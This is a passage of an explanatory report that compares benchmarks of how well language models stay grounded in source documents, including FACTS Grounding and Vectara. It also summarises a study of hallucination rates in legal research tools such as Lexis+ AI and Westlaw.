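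Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Google DeepMind classified 31.6% of the FACTS Grounding prompts as fact finding and 29.7% as finding and summarizing information, while every Vectara prompt asks for a summary of the whole text. FACTS Grounding is also designed to disqualify evasive answers. A model that stays close to the source's wording could do well on Vectara's test without answering a difficult question usefully. The two benchmarks also use different checkers, and nobody has run both checkers on the same answers to measure how much that matters.

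Across the rankings, a more capable model isn't necessarily better grounded. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score in the wider FACTS suite, which also tests knowledge, search and images, but it scored below its predecessor on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also reason before answering, and both did well on FACTS Grounding, so reasoning doesn't necessarily harm grounding.

### Legal research tools

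The best evidence from paid products comes from legal research tools. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell products that search a legal database and write an answer with citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked these products more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so the measure is broader than grounding.

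Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. GPT-4, answering without a legal database, hallucinated in 43%. The tests took place in 2024, before Thomson Reuters developed the models described above, so the rates don't apply to current products. But they show that giving a model access to the relevant documents didn't guarantee that it would report their contents correctly.

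Of the two tools with the lowest rate, Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.
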